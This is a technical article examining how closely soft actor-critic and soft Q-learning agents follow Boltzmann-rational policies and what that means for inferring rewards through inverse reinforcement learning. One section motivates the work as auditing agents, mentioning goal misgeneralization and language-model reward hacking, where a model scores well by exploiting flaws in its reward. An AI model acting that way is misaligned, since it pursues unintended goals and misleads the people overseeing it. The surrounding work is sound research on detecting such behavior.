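# How closely soft actor-critic and soft Q-learning agents match Boltzmann-rational policies

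## Background: training with an entropy bonus and inferring rewards from behavior

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from rewards which actions to take. Soft Q-learning (SQL) and soft actor-critic (SAC) are reinforcement learning algorithms that Tuomas Haarnoja and colleagues, most of them at the University of California, Berkeley, published in 2017 and 2018. Both algorithms reward the agent for acting randomly as well as for doing its task. Under ideal conditions, the agent learns to take each action with probability proportional to an exponential of that action's value. Physicists call this kind of distribution a Boltzmann distribution.

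Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward from observed behavior. This requires a model of how rewards produce behavior, and a common choice is an agent whose action probabilities follow the same Boltzmann distribution. In theory, then, SAC and SQL produce the kind of agent that many IRL methods assume.

### States, policies and values

The standard setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, a reward r(s,a) for taking action a in state s, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) starts with a more general setting, where the agent receives only observations of the world. An MDP is the simpler case in which the observation reveals the whole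 state.

A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards along one run, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (Blumenthal, Claussen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the discount with a warehouse robot that earns 1 at its goal, 0 in an empty cell and −0.01 in a hazardous cell. At every step, the robot has a 10% chance of breaking down permanently, and a discount of γ = 0.9 represents this risk. A goal ten steps away is worth 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, while a goal five steps away is worth about 0.59, so the robot does better on a short route through the hazards than on a long one that avoids them.

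A Q-function gives the expected return from taking action a in state s and following some policy afterwards. If the later behavior maximizes reward, this is the hard Q-function, and it satisfies the Bellman equation

Q_hard(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[ max over b of Q_hard(s′,b) ]

where E averages over the possible next states s′. An agent that knows this function can simply take the action with the largest value, so some deterministic policy is always among the best. That is awkward for an observer. A deterministic agent shows which action it ranks first and gives no hint of how narrowly the others lost.

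### Entropy and KL divergence

Entropy measures how random a policy is in a given state:

H(π(·|s)) = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s)

Entropy is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. A policy that always takes the same action has entropy 0, one that chooses between two actions with equal probability has entropy log 2, or 0.69 nats, and one that chooses equally among four has 1.39 nats. For continuous actions, such as the torque on a robot's joint, an integral replaces the sum and the entropy can be negative.

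The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the mismatch between two distributions p and q:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(a) log( p(a)/q(a) )

The KL divergence between p and q is zero when they agree and positive otherwise, and its value depends on their order. Suppose the target policy takes two actions with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, while the trained policy takes each half the time. The reverse KL divergence, which averages over the trained policy's actions, is then 0.51 nats, while the forward KL divergence, which averages over the target's actions, is 0.37 nats.

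### The entropy-regularized objective and its solution

SAC and SQL both aim at the policy that maximizes

J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ ( r(s,a) + α H(π(·|s)) ) ]

where s and a are the state and action at step t. The weight α is the temperature. As it falls toward zero the problem turns back into ordinary reinforcement learning, and as it rises the best policy becomes more random. Only the size of the rewards relative to α matters: doubling both leaves the best policy as it was.

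The policy that maximizes J is the soft-optimal policy, also known as the maximum causal entropy policy. Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, characterize it by three equations:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[ V(s′) ]

V(s) = α log Σ exp( Q(s,a)/α )

π(a|s) = exp( (Q(s,a) − V(s))/α )

Here Q is the soft Q-function, which includes the current reward, future rewards and future entropy bonuses, but not the entropy of the agent's current choice. The soft value, V, also includes that entropy. The equations for Q and V, called the soft Bellman equations, differ from the hard version only in replacing the maximum with the log of a sum of exponentials, which is a softened maximum.

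The solution for a single state takes only a few lines to derive. Hold the values Q(a) fixed and look for the distribution p that maximizes Σ p(a)Q(a) + αH(p). Write Z for Σ exp(Q(a)/α), and let b(a) = exp(Q(a)/α)/Z be the Boltzmann distribution. Taking logarithms of b gives Q(a) = α log b(a) + α log Z. Substituting this for Q(a) gives

Σ p(a)Q(a) + αH(p) = α log Z − α D(p ‖ b)

The divergence is never negative and is zero only when p equals b. So b is the unique best distribution, and the highest attainable score is α log Z, which is V. Haarnoja and colleagues use this identity, with α set to 1, in their proofs. An agent that follows p scores below this maximum by α times the reverse KL divergence in that state. At a temperature of 0.1, a mismatch of half a nat lowers the score by 0.05 units of reward, so an agent with a low temperature can match its Boltzmann target poorly and still score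 close to the maximum.

If two actions have soft Q-values 1 and 0, an agent with temperature α = 1 picks the better one 73% of the time. Its soft value V is 1.31, of which 0.73 is expected value and 0.58 is entropy bonus. At α = 0.1 it picks the better action more than 99.99% of the time. At α = 10 the split is 52.5% to 47.5%, and V is 7.44, nearly all of it from the entropy bonus. The log of the odds between two actions equals the difference in their Q-values divided by α. Adding the same constant to every Q-value in a state leaves these odds unchanged, so an observer could not detect it from the agent's choices.

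With many states, the same argument applies at each one, as long as Q includes future entropy bonuses. The agent therefore favors states where it will have several good options later.

Blumenthal and colleagues derive the same objective differently. They start with the trajectories of an agent that acts uniformly at random, reweight each by the exponential of its total reward divided by α, and look for the policy whose trajectory distribution is closest to the reweighted one in reverse KL divergence. The environment's transition probabilities appear in both distributions and cancel, leaving expected reward plus α times entropy as the quantity to maximize. An exact match may be impossible because the agent controls its actions but not chance events in the environment. Blumenthal and colleagues add that no physical law requires this target, so maximum entropy is a postulate in reinforcement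 learning.

### Soft policy iteration

The soft Bellman equations tie the value of every state to the values of its successors, so they call for an iterative solution. Soft policy iteration alternates two steps, evaluation and improvement, starting from any policy π. To evaluate π, fill a table with arbitrary Q-values and replace each entry again and again by

r(s,a) + γ E[ Q(s′,a′) − α log π(a′|s′) ]

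with a′ drawn from π. The average of −α log π is the entropy bonus, and the table converges to the soft Q-function of π. To improve the policy, replace it in every state by the permitted distribution that lies closest, in reverse KL divergence, to exp(Q/α)/Z.

The one-state identity explains why the improvement step works. An agent that follows the new policy for one choice and the old policy from then on scores at least as well as one that follows the old policy throughout. Extending the switch to the second choice, then the third, and so on never lowers the score, so the new policy's soft Q-values are at least as high as the old policy's for every state and action.

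Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) state in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* that, from any start, the procedure converges to the best policy in the permitted set. This limit is the soft-optimal policy if the set contains every distribution over actions, but if it contains only Gaussians, the limit is the best Gaussian policy, which may differ greatly from a Boltzmann distribution. The theorem assumes finitely many actions, and the procedure's two steps can run exactly only when the values fit in a table.

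The 2017 paper also gives a convergence result for soft Q-iteration, which applies the soft Bellman equations repeatedly without using a policy. Each round multiplies the largest error in the table by at most γ, so there is only one solution and every starting table converges to it. At γ = 0.9 the error falls at least tenfold in about 22 rounds, and at γ = 0.99 in about 230.

### Soft Q-learning

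SQL replaces the table with a neural network Q_θ, the critic, where θ stands for the network's adjustable parameters. The agent stores its experience in a replay buffer, as records of a state, an action, the reward and the next state. Training then minimizes the average over those records of

½ ( r + γ V_target(s′) − Q_θ(s,a) )²

V_target is the soft value computed from an older copy of the critic. The copy stays fixed for a while so that updating the critic does not immediately change its training target.

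With a handful of discrete actions the algorithm needs no other network. The program adds up the exponentials, normalizes them and draws an action from the result. Continuous actions bring two difficulties, since the sum becomes an integral and drawing from its exponential has no simple recipe. For the integral, Haarnoja and colleagues sample actions from a convenient distribution and average the exponentials, each divided by the sampling density. For the drawing, they train a second network that turns random noise into actions. Its loss is the reverse KL divergence

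D( π_φ(·|s) ‖ exp( (Q_θ(s,·) − V_θ(s))/α ) )

between the distribution π_φ of the network's actions (φ being its parameters) and the critic's Boltzmann policy. They lower this divergence with a method called Stein variational gradient descent. It takes a batch of sampled actions, 32 in most of their experiments, and moves them uphill on the critic's values while pushing them away from one another with a strength proportional to α. Without that second push the actions would gather at a peak of the critic's values.

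Haarnoja and colleagues tested the sampler on a point moving in a plane with four symmetrically placed goals. The trained agent's paths led to all four, whereas an agent trained with DDPG, which learns a deterministic policy, settled on one. The researchers also plotted sampled actions over the critic's values at three positions. The actions followed the shape of the values and split into two clusters where the critic had two peaks. This is encouraging, but it is a visual check of the sampler against the agent's own critic, so an agent whose critic had the wrong values would pass just as well.

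### Soft actor-critic

SAC, which Haarnoja and colleagues introduced in *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018), stays closer to soft policy iteration. It has a critic Q_θ and a separate policy network π_φ, the actor. The SQL critic estimates the soft Q-function of the best policy. The SAC critic estimates the soft Q-function of whatever policy the actor currently has, by minimizing the average over the replay buffer of

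½ ( Q_θ(s,a) − r − γ( Q_target(s′,a′) − α log π_φ(a′|s′) ) )²

where the program draws a′ afresh from the actor. (The original version trained a third network for V, which its designers later found they could do without.)

Soft actor-critic estimates the soft value from a single sampled action, while SQL uses a sum or integral over all actions. Blumenthal and colleagues explain why one sample can be enough. If the actor matched the critic's Boltzmann policy exactly, Q − α log π would equal α log Z for every action, so any single draw would give the exact soft value. A real actor does not match exactly, and its errors feed back into the critic. The single-sample estimates are noisy and, by the one-state identity, their average falls below α log Z by α times the reverse KL divergence.

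The actor's loss is the average, over stored states and over the actor's own actions, of

α log π_φ(a|s) − Q_θ(s,a)

This equals α times the reverse KL divergence from the actor to the critic's Boltzmann policy, minus α log Z, where Z is that policy's normalizing constant. Z does not depend on the actor, so training can push the actor toward the Boltzmann policy without computing Z.

In practice, SAC's actor is normally a Gaussian whose mean and spread come from a neural network, which limits the shapes its action distribution can take. Two critics train side by side, and the updates use the smaller of their estimates because value estimates in this kind of learning tend to be too high. The later version also adjusts α during training to hold the average entropy near a target. When Haarnoja and colleagues evaluate a SAC agent, they have it take the mean action, so recordings made in that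 mode show deterministic behavior, without the randomness that the entropy bonus rewarded during training.

None of the convergence proofs covers the versions with neural networks. Blumenthal and colleagues note that the guarantees generally fail once a network replaces the table, and that this failure is seen in practice. Even on the mountain car benchmark, in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, they report that learned solutions fall well short of the known optimal control.

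### Inferring a reward from behavior

An IRL problem is an MDP with the reward missing. In its place the observer has a record D of states and the actions that the agent took in them. For any candidate reward R the observer can work out the Q-function Q_R and, from it, the probability of the recorded actions:

P(D|R) = Π exp( β Q_R(s,a) ) / Σ exp( β Q_R(s,b) )

In this likelihood, the product runs over the recorded pairs and the sum over all actions b available in state s. *Kernel Density Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) credits its first use to Ramachandran and Amir in 2007, and *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024) calls it the "Boltzmann rationality model". β is an inverse temperature, equal to 1/α in the notation of SAC and SQL. Both IRL papers write α for β, so a larger α means a more random agent in SAC and SQL but a less random one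 in these papers. Their Q_R is the hard Q-function, whereas an ideal SAC or SQL agent would follow a likelihood of the same form with the soft Q-function.

Maximum-likelihood IRL picks the reward that makes the observed behavior most probable. Suppose an agent faces the same choice between buttons A and B 100 times and presses A 73 times. With β = 1, the best-fitting difference in value between the buttons is log(73/27), about 0.99. An observer who assumed β = 2 would infer half that difference from the same presses.

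Bayesian IRL starts with a prior probability for each candidate reward, multiplies it by the likelihood of the observed behavior under that reward, and rescales the products so they sum to one. Suppose one hypothesis is that A is worth 1 more than B, the other is that B is worth 1 more than A, and the two start out equally likely. At β = 1, each press of A multiplies the odds in favor of the first hypothesis by e. After three presses of A and none of B, the first hypothesis has a probability of 95%.

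All but the smallest problems have too many candidate rewards to list. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes how Ramachandran and Amir's method samples rewards with a random walk that visits more probable ones more often. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) extracts either the mean reward or the most probable one from such a sample. Under a flat prior, the most probable reward is the maximum-likelihood estimate. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the environment's transition probabilities multiply every candidate's likelihood equally, so they drop out of the posterior. The observer still needs to know or learn them to compute Q_R.

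The Boltzmann likelihood is appealing partly because it tolerates imperfect demonstrations. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) says the advantages of Bayesian IRL include accepting partial demonstrations and demonstrators who make mistakes. A model that allowed only optimal actions would assign zero probability to the true reward after one mistake. The Boltzmann model treats mistakes as improbable but possible, and gives lower probability to those that lose more expected return.

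### Why apply this to an artificial agent?

Inferring an agent's reward from its behavior can be useful even when the engineers who trained it wrote that reward down, because the agent may end up pursuing a different goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents that stay competent in new surroundings while pursuing something their designers never intended. This tends to happen when several reward functions fit the behavior in training equally well but differ in other situations. An observer using inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) faces the same ambiguity, since more than one reward can explain the same behavior.

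Several papers have attempted this kind of audit on language models. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) treats the outputs of models trained on human feedback as demonstrations and recovers a reward model from them. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) uses the Bayesian approach and argues that an auditor also needs to know how far to trust the inferred objective. *IR³* (2026) reconstructs the objective to find features that correspond to reward hacking, or scoring well by exploiting flaws in the reward.

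All of these depend on an assumed link between reward and behavior that people seldom test on trained agents. Brown and Young (2026) tested a version of it in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of a given color and shape in small mazes, then placed each agent in mazes with two objects and counted which one it reached first, over 100 runs for each of 276 pairs. A Boltzmann model gives each object a single score and calculates the odds of each choice from the difference between the two objects' scores. Brown and Young fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs and correctly predicted the more frequent choice in the remaining quarter 89.73% of the time.

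That is strong evidence that the agents had consistent preferences, but weaker evidence for the exponential form, because a prediction counted as correct if it matched the agent's favorite, however often the agent chose it. The test would treat an agent that chose its favorite 99% of the time the same as one that chose it 60% of the time, though the rewards inferred from the two would be very different. Brown and Young also used PPO, a widely used algorithm that adjusts the policy directly, and their model concerned choices between whole objects rather than single moves.

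SAC and SQL look like the best case for a Boltzmann likelihood, because a Boltzmann policy is the exact solution to the problem they are trained to solve, whereas for a human demonstrator the model is a guess about psychology. The researcher can read the temperature from the training code and inspect the critic. In an experiment, the researcher also knows the true reward and can compare it with the inferred one. If the Boltzmann model failed badly even for these agents, there would be little reason to trust it for agents that were not trained toward a Boltzmann policy.

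In theory, an agent's policy matches the soft-optimal policy if the problem is finite, the values are exact, the policy is unrestricted, the temperature is fixed and training runs to convergence. In practice, none of these conditions is guaranteed. This leaves open how close agents come to the soft-optimal policy, and how much the remaining gap distorts the reward that an observer infers.

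## Several different policies are called Boltzmann-rational

The policy that SAC and SQL aim at has the same exponential form as the likelihood in much of Bayesian IRL, but the values in the exponent are different. Researchers call both "Boltzmann", along with at least two other models. An observer who assumes the wrong model will misinterpret the behavior of even a perfectly trained agent.

### Hard and soft values

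Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list the three behavioral models that IRL papers use most: plain optimality, "Boltzmann rationality" and maximal causal entropy. By Boltzmann rationality they mean the hard-Boltzmann policy,

π(a|s) ∝ exp( β Q_hard(s,a) )

which is the model behind Ramachandran and Amir's likelihood. Maximal causal entropy, for which they cite Ziebart's 2010 thesis, is the soft-optimal policy, with the soft Q-function in the exponent.

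The hard-Boltzmann policy values each action as if the agent will act optimally from the next step on, even though the agent will keep choosing randomly under that policy. The soft-optimal policy avoids this mismatch because the soft Q-function accounts for the agent's later randomness.

The two policies differ in a small example. Action L ends the episode with reward 1. Action R gives no reward and leads to a state with ten equivalent actions, each of which ends the episode with reward 0.8. There is no discount, α is 0.2 and β is 1/α = 5. The hard Q-values are 1 for L and 0.8 for R, so the log-odds of L are (1 − 0.8)/0.2 = 1, and the hard-Boltzmann policy picks L 73% of the time.

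The soft value of the second state is 0.8 + 0.2 × log 10, or 1.26, because choosing evenly among ten actions adds an entropy bonus of 0.46. R's soft value now exceeds L's by 0.26, so the soft-optimal policy picks R 79% of the time. It collects less reward on average than the hard-Boltzmann policy (0.84 against 0.95), but its total including the entropy bonus is higher (1.31 against 1.19). Perfectly trained SAC and SQL agents would also pick R 79% of the time, because they maximize this total.

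Lowering the temperature makes the disagreement harder to see but does not remove it. At α = 0.05, the hard-Boltzmann policy picks L 98% of the time and the soft-optimal policy picks it 85% of the time, and both probabilities approach 100% as α approaches zero. But the odds of R against L are ten times higher under the soft-optimal policy at every temperature, and an observer uses these odds to infer a reward. The two policies agree in a state only if every action there leads to the same difference between soft and hard future value. This condition always holds at the last decision in an episode.

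### The critic's Boltzmann policy

Researchers can compute a third policy, the critic's Boltzmann policy, directly from a trained agent's value network. This policy equals the soft-optimal policy if the critic has learned the optimal soft Q-function, but a SAC critic learns the values of the current actor, which may be far from optimal.

Suppose that, partway through training, the actor always takes the same one of the ten equivalent actions. Its entropy there is zero, so an accurate critic gives R a value of 0.8, and the critic's Boltzmann policy picks L 73% of the time. An actor that matched this policy exactly in the first state would look like a hard-Boltzmann agent. With more training, the actor should spread over the ten actions, the value of R should rise to 1.26, and the critic's policy should pick R more often than L. A close match between actor and critic is therefore weak evidence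 that either is near the soft-optimal policy.

Some agents follow a Boltzmann policy over values that exclude entropy. Jain, Akhound-Sadegh and Ravanbakhsh (2024), in *Sampling from Energy-based Policies using Diffusion*, train an agent to choose actions in proportion to exp(Q^π/T), where T is the temperature and Q^π is the expected reward from the agent's own behavior. They point out that the maximum entropy framework uses the soft Q-function instead. Their policy also differs from the hard-Boltzmann policy, because Q^π accounts for the agent's later mistakes. If one of the ten actions in the example is worth 0.8 and the other nine 0, an agent following their policy at T = 0.2 picks the good one 86% of the time. This makes R worth 0.69, so the agent picks L 83% of the time. The hard-Boltzmann policy still picks L 73% of the time, and the soft-optimal policy 70%.

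### Distributions over whole trajectories

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), Ziebart, Maas and colleagues assign probabilities to whole sequences of decisions instead of single actions. If the dynamics are deterministic (each action has only one possible outcome), their model gives each trajectory a probability proportional to exp(total reward/α). The original ten-action example has eleven trajectories. One has weight exp(1/0.2) and ten have weight exp(0.8/0.2), so the ten that begin with R have a combined probability of 79%, the same as under the soft-optimal policy.

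*Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that the 2010 causal model is identical to the 2008 model when the dynamics are deterministic and there is no discount. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the equivalence by summing log-probabilities along a trajectory. Each step contributes (Q − V)/α, and when the dynamics are deterministic, Q is the reward plus the V of the next state. Every V except the first cancels, leaving the total reward minus the starting state's V, all divided by α.

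With a discount, the match is no longer exact. Gleave and Toyer keep the formula by replacing the ordinary likelihood with a "discounted likelihood", in which the probability of each action is raised to the power γᵗ. In the example with γ = 0.9, weighting trajectories by their discounted reward gives R a probability of 71%, while the soft-optimal policy gives it 66%, because that policy discounts the entropy bonus in the second state as well as the reward.

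Random dynamics cause a larger split. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, derives the trajectory distribution by attaching to each step a yes-or-no variable that is "yes" with probability exp(r/α), for rewards that are never positive, and then conditioning on every variable being "yes". A trajectory's probability is then proportional to

(probability of its chance events) × exp( total reward/α )

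Conditioning on success makes good luck more likely as well as good actions. The corresponding equation for Q, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also gives, is

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + α log E[ exp( V(s′)/α ) ]

The soft Bellman equation averages V(s′) over next states. Exact inference in the control-as-inference model instead uses log E[exp V(s′)], so a single very good outcome can dominate, even if it is unlikely and the alternatives are terrible. Levine calls the resulting behavior risk seeking.

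Gleave and Toyer illustrate this with a choice between a sure path to a goal worth 1 and a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise ends in a state worth −100. Without discounting, the sure path has weight exp(1/α), and the shortcut has half that weight plus a negligible amount from the −100 state. The trajectory distribution therefore gives the shortcut a third of the probability, even at very low temperatures. The shortcut's expected reward is −49.5, so at α = 1 a soft-optimal agent would take it about once in 10²² attempts. No policy could reproduce the trajectory distribution, because the shortcut succeeds almost every time under that distribution and a policy can't change its actual 50% success rate.

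The table gives the share of choices that each model assigns in these examples, with α = 0.2 and no discount.

| Model | L, when all ten actions are worth 0.8 | L, when one is worth 0.8 and nine are worth 0 | Risky shortcut |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard-Boltzmann | 73% | 73% | about 0% |
| Boltzmann over own expected reward | 73% | 83% | about 0% |
| Soft-optimal | 21% | 70% | about 0% |
| Trajectory-level | 21% | 70% | 33% |

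Levine fixes the model by requiring the fitted distribution to use the true dynamics, which again gives the soft-optimal policy, as in Blumenthal and colleagues' derivation. The word "causal" in "maximum causal entropy" refers to the same restriction: the entropy at each step depends only on what the agent knows by then. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) explains the benefit differently. Maximizing the entropy of whole trajectories adds a bonus for randomness in the environment, which would draw the agent toward unpredictable places, and causal entropy removes that bonus.

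Gleave and Toyer note that Guided Cost Learning, which scaled IRL to simulated robots, still builds on the older trajectory-level model and is well founded only for deterministic dynamics. The later Adversarial IRL can start from the causal version, but many of its main results also require deterministic dynamics. Either method could therefore infer the wrong reward from a perfect SAC agent in a task with random outcomes.

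### When the soft-optimal policy prefers the worse outcome

In the ten-action example, the policy gives up a little reward for a large gain in entropy. Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025), in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, built a problem in which this trade is much worse and trained SAC on it. The agent first picks a number between −1 and 1. A negative number leads to a "good" state and any other number to a "bad" one. In the good state the agent picks again, earning 1 for a number between −0.1 and 0.1, and −20 for any other number. In the bad state every number earns −1. The temperature is 1 and γ is 0.99.

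An agent that maximizes only reward should go to the good state and then aim for the middle. Zhang and colleagues ran PPO without an entropy bonus, and it learned to do this. SAC's policy in the first state settled around the center of the bad half, and almost all of its trajectories ended with −1.

For the first state, Zhang and colleagues calculate exact soft Q-values of −0.603 for actions that lead to the good state and −0.304 for actions that lead to the bad one. The bad state has the higher value because all of its actions are equally good, so the agent can spread its choices over the full range, while the good state confines it to a tenth of that range. The difference is only 0.299, and the two halves of the action range are equally wide, so the soft-optimal policy goes to the bad state e^0.299/(1 + e^0.299) = 57% of the time and to the good state 43%.

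SAC far overshot its target. Part of the excess comes from the later states. A Gaussian has tails, so in the good state the actor had to become very narrow (a standard deviation of 0.027) to avoid the −20, which lowered its entropy. Zhang and colleagues give soft Q-values of −1.696 and −0.485 under the learned Gaussians. With those values, the critic's Boltzmann policy would go to the bad state 77% of the time. The means and spreads they report imply a smaller gap between the Q-values, which would bring that figure closer to 71%. The rest arises in the first state, where a single Gaussian cannot fit a target split between two sides.

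The best possible average reward is 1. The soft-optimal policy would average about −0.15, and SAC averaged close to −1. The entropy objective accounts for a little over half of the lost reward, and the actor's failure to match the soft-optimal policy accounts for the rest.

The temperature is also high for rewards of this size. Zhang and colleagues show that, at any temperature, some reward in the bad state will mislead the soft-optimal policy even though the good state is still the better choice. Here those rewards lie between 1 − α log 10 and 1. At α = 1 the interval runs from −1.3 to 1, which includes the −1 they used. At α = 0.2 it runs only from 0.54 to 1, and the soft-optimal policy would avoid a bad state with a reward of −1 more than 99.9% of the time.

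### The bifurcation theorem

Zhang and colleagues generalize the toy problem into a theorem about any MDP with continuous actions. Pick a state s and insert a new state between s and each of its successors. In the new state the agent chooses a number from two intervals. Numbers in the first interval continue to the original successor, and numbers in the second end the episode. If the intervals have widths w₁ and w₂ and their actions have values Q₁ and Q₂, the soft value of the new state is

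V = α log( w₁ exp(Q₁/α) + w₂ exp(Q₂/α) )

The designer can give V any value by adjusting the widths and the reward for ending the episode. The soft Q-values at s depend on the V of these new states, so the designer can make the soft-optimal policy at s follow any chosen distribution without changing the policy in the other original states.

A small extra reward for continuing can cancel the discount from the added step, so that the construction doesn't change the best reward-maximizing policy. Repeating the construction at every state yields an MDP whose soft-optimal policy earns as little as the worst policy of the original, while the best policy still earns as much as before. The hard Q-values at the original states don't change, so the hard-Boltzmann policy there stays the same. There is therefore no general bound on how far apart the hard-Boltzmann and soft-optimal policies can be.

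The theorem shows that such problems exist but doesn't show that they are common. To look for the effect in practice, Zhang and colleagues compared SAC and PPO on six control tasks. SAC did worse than PPO at steering a fast vehicle along a path, flying a quadrotor with realistic dynamics, and controlling a four-legged robot. It did better at balancing a two-link arm, getting around a wall, and hopping. When they gave the quadrotor simplified dynamics, SAC learned to fly it.

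A second critic, trained on the same data as the usual one, left entropy out of its values. In a state where the vehicle was about to leave its path, the usual critic gave the highest value to an action that took the vehicle further off course. The second critic gave the highest value to an action that steered back toward the path, as PPO had also learned to do.

Zhang and colleagues then used the second critic in training. Their variant, SAC-AdaEnt, compares the two critics' values on a sample of actions in each state and trains the actor on the entropy-free values wherever the two differ too much. The average return rose from −475 to −248 on the quadrotor and from −2,004 to −1,250 on the vehicle, though the vehicle result is less certain because the standard deviations were above 700. SQL also did badly on both tasks and improved with the same change. Automatic temperature tuning, which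 applies one α to every state, helped on the vehicle but hurt on the quadrotor.

These results are good evidence that entropy in the values contributed to the failures. They do not show how close SAC came to its target, the soft-optimal policy, because nobody calculated that policy for these tasks. As in the toy problem, the Gaussian actor may have caused much of the poor performance.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the same distortion helps in other tasks, so they do not conclude that maximum entropy methods are unsuitable for control. On the hopping robot, it led SAC to lean forward, which looked poor at that stage of training but made higher rewards possible later. They also do not propose SAC-AdaEnt as a practical algorithm, because comparing the two critics over the whole action space is unrealistic when actions have many dimensions.

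### The target depends on how the actions are described

In the ten-action example, the ten equivalent actions could be ten buttons wired to the same motor. If the designer removes nine of them, the agent can still achieve the same things, but the soft-optimal policy's probability of picking L rises from 21% to 73%. *Decoupling Regularization from the Action Space* (Mohammadpour, Frejinger and Bacon, 2024) gives a similar example with n + 1 equally rewarding paths, n of which begin with the same first move. The soft-optimal policy takes the remaining path with probability 1/(n + 1) at any temperature.

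Copies of an action affect the hard-Boltzmann policy only when they are in the current state, because copies in later states don't change the maximum. If the designer offers L itself as ten identical buttons, the policy presses one of them 96% of the time.

The effect can grow with each step. Mohammadpour and colleagues ran tabular SQL at a temperature of 0.4 on an n-dimensional grid. The agent can move either way along each dimension and receives a reward of −1 per step until it reaches the far corner. Above six dimensions, it took extremely long to get there. In six dimensions, choosing evenly among the 12 moves gives an entropy bonus of 0.4 × log 12 = 0.99 per step, slightly less than the penalty. In seven dimensions there are 14 moves and the bonus is 1.06, so from there on the agent makes a net gain with each step it wanders at random.

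For continuous actions, the choice of units matters too. Multiplying the action values by c adds log c to the entropy for each action dimension. Mohammadpour and colleagues give the example of a robot whose designer expresses acceleration in feet per minute squared instead of meters per second squared. The numbers grow by a factor of about 11,800, which adds 9.4 nats of entropy per step, equivalent to 1.9 units of reward at α = 0.2.

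If every episode has the same length, this adds a constant to every policy's score and does not change the soft-optimal policy. If the agent's actions affect when the episode ends, the policy changes, because the extra bonus can outweigh a time penalty of 1 per step. The policy can also change if the designer rescales the actions in some states but not in others.

Rescaling actions can also break automatic temperature tuning. SAC's default target entropy for a single action dimension is −1. If actions range from −0.005 to 0.005, the highest possible entropy is log 0.01, or −4.6 nats. The agent can never reach the target, so the tuning rule raises the temperature without limit.

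For discrete actions, Mohammadpour and colleagues propose dividing the temperature in each state by the logarithm of its number of actions, so that the largest entropy bonus is the same in every state. In their example with n + 1 paths, the lone path then has probability 1/3 for any n of at least 2. In the ten-action example, the second state becomes worth exactly 1, and the agent is indifferent between L and R. This variant outperformed standard SQL at designing drug molecules. In that task, the number of available actions varies between states, and standard SQL favors states with many actions. But because this agent's temperature also varies between states, a Boltzmann likelihood with a single β no longer describes it, even with the correct soft Q-function.

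## How to measure the distance from the soft-optimal policy

SAC trains its actor toward the critic's Boltzmann policy, but an observer who assumes the agent is soft-optimal needs to know how far the actor is from the soft-optimal policy. The distance from the actor to the critic's Boltzmann policy, or actor–critic gap, is easier to measure because the researcher has both networks. The distance to the soft-optimal policy depends on the true values, so the researcher must either solve the task or find a test that doesn't need the solution.

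### A good fit to the critic can hide a large error

Suppose two actions end the episode with rewards of 1 and 0.8. At α = 0.2, the soft-optimal policy takes the better action 73% of the time. If the critic wrongly values the worse action at 1.6, an actor that fits the critic perfectly takes the better action only 5% of the time. The actor–critic gap is then zero, but the reverse KL divergence from the actor to the soft-optimal policy is 1.1 nats.

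Fitting the actor more closely to an inaccurate critic can make the agent worse. In *Greedification Operators for Policy Optimization*, Chan, Silva and colleagues (2021) work out when an update that shrinks the actor–critic gap also raises the soft return (the expected discounted reward plus entropy bonuses). The gain from the better fit must exceed the critic's error, measured by how much more the critic overestimates the new policy's actions than the old policy's. In a single state at α = 0.02, shrinking the gap by half a nat is equivalent to gaining 0.01 units of reward, so an error of 0.01 cancels the improvement.

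The actor–critic gap is much more informative if the critic is accurate. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) prove in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* that if the critic has the exact soft Q-values of the actor's policy, the agent's soft return falls short of the maximum by at most α/(1 − γ) times the average actor–critic gap. But this average is over the states that the soft-optimal policy visits, which the trained agent may rarely reach.

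Checking every such state also matters. In the earlier ten-action example, the actor that always took the same action matched its critic in the first state, but its gap in the second state was log 10, or 2.3 nats.

### The soft-return identity

Mei and colleagues also prove an exact relation between the soft return and the distance to the soft-optimal policy. Write π* for the soft-optimal policy, V* for its soft value, and V^π for the soft value of the trained policy π. Because π* has the Boltzmann form, every action satisfies

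V*(s) = r(s,a) + γ E[ V*(s′) ] − α log π*(a|s)

The trained policy's value V^π(s) is the average, over the actions that π takes, of r(s,a) + γ E[V^π(s′)] − α log π(a|s). Averaging the equation for V* over the same actions and subtracting gives

V*(s) − V^π(s) = α D( π ‖ π* ) + γ E[ V*(s′) − V^π(s′) ]

The last term is the same difference one step later. Substituting the equation into itself again and again produces a sum of KL divergences, with the one at step t multiplied by αγᵗ. The weights γᵗ add up to 1/(1 − γ), so

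J(π*) − J(π) = α/(1 − γ) × average of D( π ‖ π* )

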